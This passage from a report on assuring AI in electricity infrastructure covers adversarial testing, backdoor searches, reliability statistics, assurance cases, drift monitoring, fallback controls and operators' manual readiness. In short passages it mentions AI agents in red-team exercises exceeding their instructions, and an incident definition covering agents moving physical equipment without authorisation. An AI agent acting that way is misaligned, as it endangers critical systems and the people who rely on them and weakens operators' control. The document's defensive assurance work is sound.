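Ordinary tests cover what usually happens, but an attacker looks for rare cases in which the model fails. Engineers can imitate an attacker by using a program to make slight changes to the readings from the eight failures in the test year and search for changes that push a failing transformer down the list. The ranking model might pass if no change of 1 °C or less to a single sensor removes any of the eight from the first 50 places. Engineers should also test the voltage model with readings that are stuck, late or missing. These tests complement the search for backdoors, because a model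 without a backdoor can still be easy to mislead.

A red team simulates attacks on the whole system, including its staff. It might phone the control room and ask someone to install an urgent "update". Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure: explainability, resistance to attack, control of supply-chain risk, incident response, and the time from detection to containment. Suppose a wrong voltage damages equipment after ten minutes. If staff notice the red team's interference after six minutes but take another nine to stop it, the system fails the test.

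CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular red-team exercises because the system and the attacks both change. AI agents can take part, but they may go beyond their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises using agents in these exercises only where going beyond their instructions couldn't harm critical systems. At a utility, that means letting them attack the hardware-in-the-loop equipment while it is disconnected from the plant.

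### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but failures are much rarer than healthy transformers. Suppose the company checks all 2,000 transformers every month, eight fail in a year, and the model catches 90 per cent of failures:

- Checks per year: 2,000 × 12 = 24,000
- True alarms: 90 per cent of 8 = about 7
- False alarms: 1 per cent of the other 23,992 checks = about 240
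- Share of alarms that are real: 7.2 ÷ 247 = about 3 per cent

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. Whether 3 per cent is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If each alarm leads to a half-day inspection, the company uses about 17 crew-days for every failure it finds, which is probably cheaper than a transformer fire. If each alarm disconnected the transformer automatically, false alarms would cause 240 needless power cuts a year.

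A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and detection to 60 per cent, there would be 24 false alarms and about five true ones. About 17 per cent of alarms would be real, but the company would miss about three failures a year instead of one. The company might do better to keep the original threshold and follow each alarm with a cheap second check, such as an oil test.

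The calculation doesn't show whether the false alarms come from many transformers or a few. They could come from the same 20 transformers every month, perhaps because of badly placed sensors. The company could then fix most of the problem with 20 site visits.

### Why testing alone cannot prove a very low failure rate

For the voltage model, the company may want to show that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, which is the strictest end of safety integrity level 1 for continuous use. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The test should be long enough that a system failing exactly once per million hours would get through it without a failure only 5 per cent of the time:

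- e^(−λt) = 0.05
- λt = −ln(0.05) = about 3
- t = 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million hours, or about 342 years for one unit

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that test conditions match those in use, that the system stays unchanged, and that no dangerous failure goes unrecognised. One failure during the test raises the time needed to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years. The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test rejects a bad system, not how likely a system that passes is to be good.

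Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing because failures are so rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli at NASA, shows this for conventional software. They would have called one failure in a million hours only "moderate reliability". Their example was a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

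Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the early faults in one program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system, a period without failures implies a 50:50 chance that the system will run for as long again before it fails. A year without failures therefore implies an even chance of another year, which is far short of a million hours. They also found diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

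These results apply at least as strongly to a model that learns from data, because weather, loads and equipment change its chance of error. Butler and Finelli noted that a system needs even more testing when its failure rate varies over time.

### Fleet data, simulation and independent devices

Testing copies of the voltage model at 200 substations at once would collect 3 million hours in about 20 months. But those months would include two summers at most, and a heatwave can affect all 200 substations together, whereas a single unit tested for 342 years would run through 342 summers. Live use would also expose every customer to a model that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Running the copies alongside the existing controls, without acting on their commands, avoids this danger but can't show how the grid would respond to those commands.

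Simulation is faster still. If the model makes one decision a minute, it makes 180 million decisions in 3 million hours. A computer simulating 1,000 decisions per second could run them all in 50 hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that accelerated tests could work for systems that receive inputs slowly, but pointed out that somebody must also check whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. If nobody thought to simulate a sensor freezing in an ice storm, none of the 180 million decisions will cover it. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they rejected the common belief that their earlier paper had set a fixed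 numerical limit.

An independent safety device reduces how much the company has to prove about the model. Suppose a relay stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous errors. The company then has to show only that the model makes fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 hours to reach the same overall target. That takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed a related argument for systems with a complicated channel and a simple one that may have no design faults. If the complicated channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel has a design fault, the chance that design faults cause both to fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic. Justifying the 1 in 100 is the difficult part, and the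 company must count worn contacts and other hardware failures separately.

The independent device is the most convincing of the three replies, provided it is in fact independent. Fleet data and simulation are still useful because they can reveal faults that the relay would otherwise have to handle.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a document that states what the operator claims about a system, gives the evidence for each claim and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Without one, a company may have a thousand pages of test results and no explanation of what they show. Part of the case for the ranking model might look like this:

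| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list catches most developing failures | Results from the test year and six months alongside staff | A new make of transformer, or a change in how crews record failures |
| A missed failure rarely leads to a fire | Relay tests and fixed inspections | A cut in the inspection budget |
| Planners can handle the false alarms | Alarm logs and exercises with planted errors | Fewer staff or more alarms |
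| The plant runs the model that engineers tested | Matching hashes and a valid signature | Any update |

The third column shows when the company should reopen the case. The second row also gives the maintenance manager a reason to object if someone proposes to pay for the model by ending inspections.

A neat structure can hide weak evidence in an assurance case. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. For example, a supplier may argue that its method has always worked. Under their formula, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the method and sees n successes in n projects should put the probability that the next project succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects therefore leave a one in 12 chance that the next one fails. An assessor should also ask for the tests that the model failed, because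 the case may omit them.

The supplier knows the model best but profits from its approval. The operator knows the plant and is responsible for it, but its project team may have promised a launch date. An independent assessor has less reason to want approval, but knows less about the plant and is often paid by the company it assesses. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level rises, from a separate person to a separate organisation. The AI Act is less demanding about independence because it lets providers of high-risk systems in its infrastructure category assess their own conformity.

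It seems best for the supplier to provide evidence about the model and for the operator to write the case and accept the remaining risk. A planner from another department could review the case for the ranking model. The company's board should appoint an outside assessor for the voltage model, so that the project team can't choose a lenient one.

### Watch for drift

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest statistical process control for monitoring a predictive maintenance model, but set no threshold. One standard tool is the p-chart, which tracks the share of items that a process flags. The company would calculate its limits from the earlier alarm figures:

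- Expected alarms per month: 247 ÷ 12 = 20.6, or p = 1.03 per cent of 2,000 transformers
- Standard deviation: √(2,000 × p × (1 − p)) = 4.5
- Limits at three standard deviations: 20.6 ± 13.5, or about 7 to 34

The company would investigate any month with fewer than 7 alarms or with 35 or more. If nothing had changed, chance alone would cause an investigation about once in 30 years. This estimate assumes alarms are independent, so the company should check the limits against its records from the period when the system ran alongside staff. Hot months may need their own limits.

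The p-chart is slow to detect small changes. If average alarms rose to 25 a month, the count would reach 35 in only about 3 per cent of months, and the company might not notice for more than two years. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up the excess from month to month, would typically detect the same rise in about ten months.

Neither chart would reveal a model that raises the usual number of alarms for the wrong transformers, so the company should also count the failures the model missed. If the model still catches 90 per cent of failures, the chance that it misses three or more out of eight is only about 4 per cent, so three misses in a year would justify an investigation. Engineers need the model's timestamped inputs and outputs to find the cause. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging these and giving the AI its own identity in the logs.

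### Treat every update as a change to the evidence

Test results from before a model was retrained don't describe the retrained model, even if it keeps the same name. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the system might become. The company should decide in advance which evidence it will need to re-examine after each kind of change.

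| Change | Data evidence | Component evidence | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new readings | Check the new readings, labels and gaps | New hash and signature | Repeat the tests on recorded data, manipulated inputs and backdoors, then run beside the old model |
| Supplier's new model | Ask what training data changed | New bill of materials and signature | Repeat every stage |
| Security fix to a library | No change | New version and hash in the inventory | Confirm that a fixed set of readings gives the same outputs |
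| New make of transformer | Check whether the data covers it | No change to the model | Test on that make, or rely on inspections |
| Connecting the ranking to automatic load control | Check for the new use | Review the new connection | Grade the system again and start from the first stage |

Updates can repair faults, close security holes and adapt a model to new conditions. But if the supplier changes the voltage model every month, 200 substations collect only 146,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, the rule of three would support only a claim of at most one dangerous failure in about 49,000 hours, 20 times weaker than the target. To support the original claim, the version would have to stay unchanged for about 20 months.

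The test evidence also weakens if the model stays the same while the grid changes, and delaying a security fix can be worse than invalidating some test results.

The company can resolve much of this conflict by handling each type of update differently. It should install security fixes quickly if the model's outputs on the fixed readings stay the same. Retraining can usually wait for a drift alarm or a yearly review. With eight failures a year, monthly retraining of the ranking would add less than one new failure each time on average, so the company would do 12 rounds of testing a year for very little new information. A new version of the voltage model can run alongside the old one at all 200 substations before it controls anything.

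The operator cannot keep the test evidence valid if the supplier can change the model without warning, as can happen with a cloud service. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. If the supplier refuses, the operator should use the service only where no safety claim depends on it.

### Let data out, and limit what comes back

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer data to flow only out of the plant, and they pair this with audited staging buffers, which are intermediate servers that hold the data and record each transfer. One-way flow suits the ranking model, which doesn't need to send anything back to the plant. The strictest version uses a data diode, often an optical link with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side. An intruder on the office side can't send anything back through that link, even with an administrator's password.

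The diode passes data only one way, so the receiver can't request a lost reading again. The sender should therefore number its messages and send each one twice. Otherwise the diode may create new gaps in the data.

The voltage model has to send commands, so a data diode can't separate it from the equipment. It should run inside the plant network and send only its logs outside that network.

A conventional controller should check every command from the voltage model. On an 11-kilovolt network, for example, it might accept settings between 10.7 and 11.3 kilovolts and allow one small step every five minutes. It should treat a late or missing command as a failure. It should also limit the number of steps per day, because a faulty model could wear out the switching equipment by moving the voltage up and down all day within the permitted range.

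If the model breaks a limit, the controller should hold the last safe setting and return to conventional automatic control. The company should practise this at the hardware-in-the-loop stage, including with the network disconnected. It should also decide who may switch the model back on, and require that person to find the cause first.

Manual control is a poor first fallback for a large system. A company with 200 substations would need 400 people a day, on 12-hour shifts, to keep one person at each around the clock. It might staff only the ten that supply hospitals and leave the rest on fixed settings. A company that removes its old automatic controls because the AI works well may have too few people to do the work of those controls.

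### Are operators ready?

A survey suggests that many operators don't know whether manual control would work. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS, a security training company, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could fully sustain safe manual operation for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 per cent said they could do so partially, and 40 per cent didn't know.

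Even 48 hours may be too short. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for at least eight days.

In a separate SANS survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Losing office IT is different from losing central control of the plant, so this isn't a direct contradiction. SANS doesn't say how many executives replied, and Hinton notes that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The answers about capability are estimates, not results from exercises.

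Only 29 per cent of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. Plant managers and front-line staff must attend incident exercises in 58 per cent of the executives' programmes, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security. The lower figure is strange because the front-line staff would have to run the plant by hand.

Official guidance on AI incidents is new and mostly meant for organisations other than infrastructure operators. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices primarily address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. An operator could adopt several directly, such as severity scores, drills, a quick way to stop an agent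 and containment checks before restarting it.

The document's narrow definition of a "control incident" covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, including moving physical equipment without authorisation. It excludes actions caused primarily by a backdoor or an attacker's hidden instructions. A utility's own plan should cover all of these, as well as ordinary errors by a model that isn't an agent, because control-room staff may not know the cause when they have to respond.

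NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until that work is finished, a contract should specify whom the operator can call at night and how quickly the supplier must answer.

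Policy researchers have begun to treat this as a problem of resilience. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption in US infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to manage its risks. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also note that AI depends on electricity, water and communications. A cloud model that helps restore power may therefore be unavailable during a blackout, which is a good reason to include a loss of power and communications in the fallback test.

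The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration on basic security, AI-enabled defence and resilience during disruption. The same month, a trade group for infrastructure operators told chief executives to prioritise their assets and test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

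The practical objection is that old plants can't easily follow such advice. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, called the coalition's recommendations excellent but 15 or 20 years late. Operators can't easily replace some systems, and taking one offline for a test might interrupt an essential service.

That is a good argument against switching off a whole grid's central control as a test, but a weaker one against smaller tests. The electricity company could run one substation by hand for eight hours on a mild day, with the automatic controls ready to take over, and then try a night and a full weekend. It would learn how many people it needs, whether the radios work and whether staff still have the key to the switch room.
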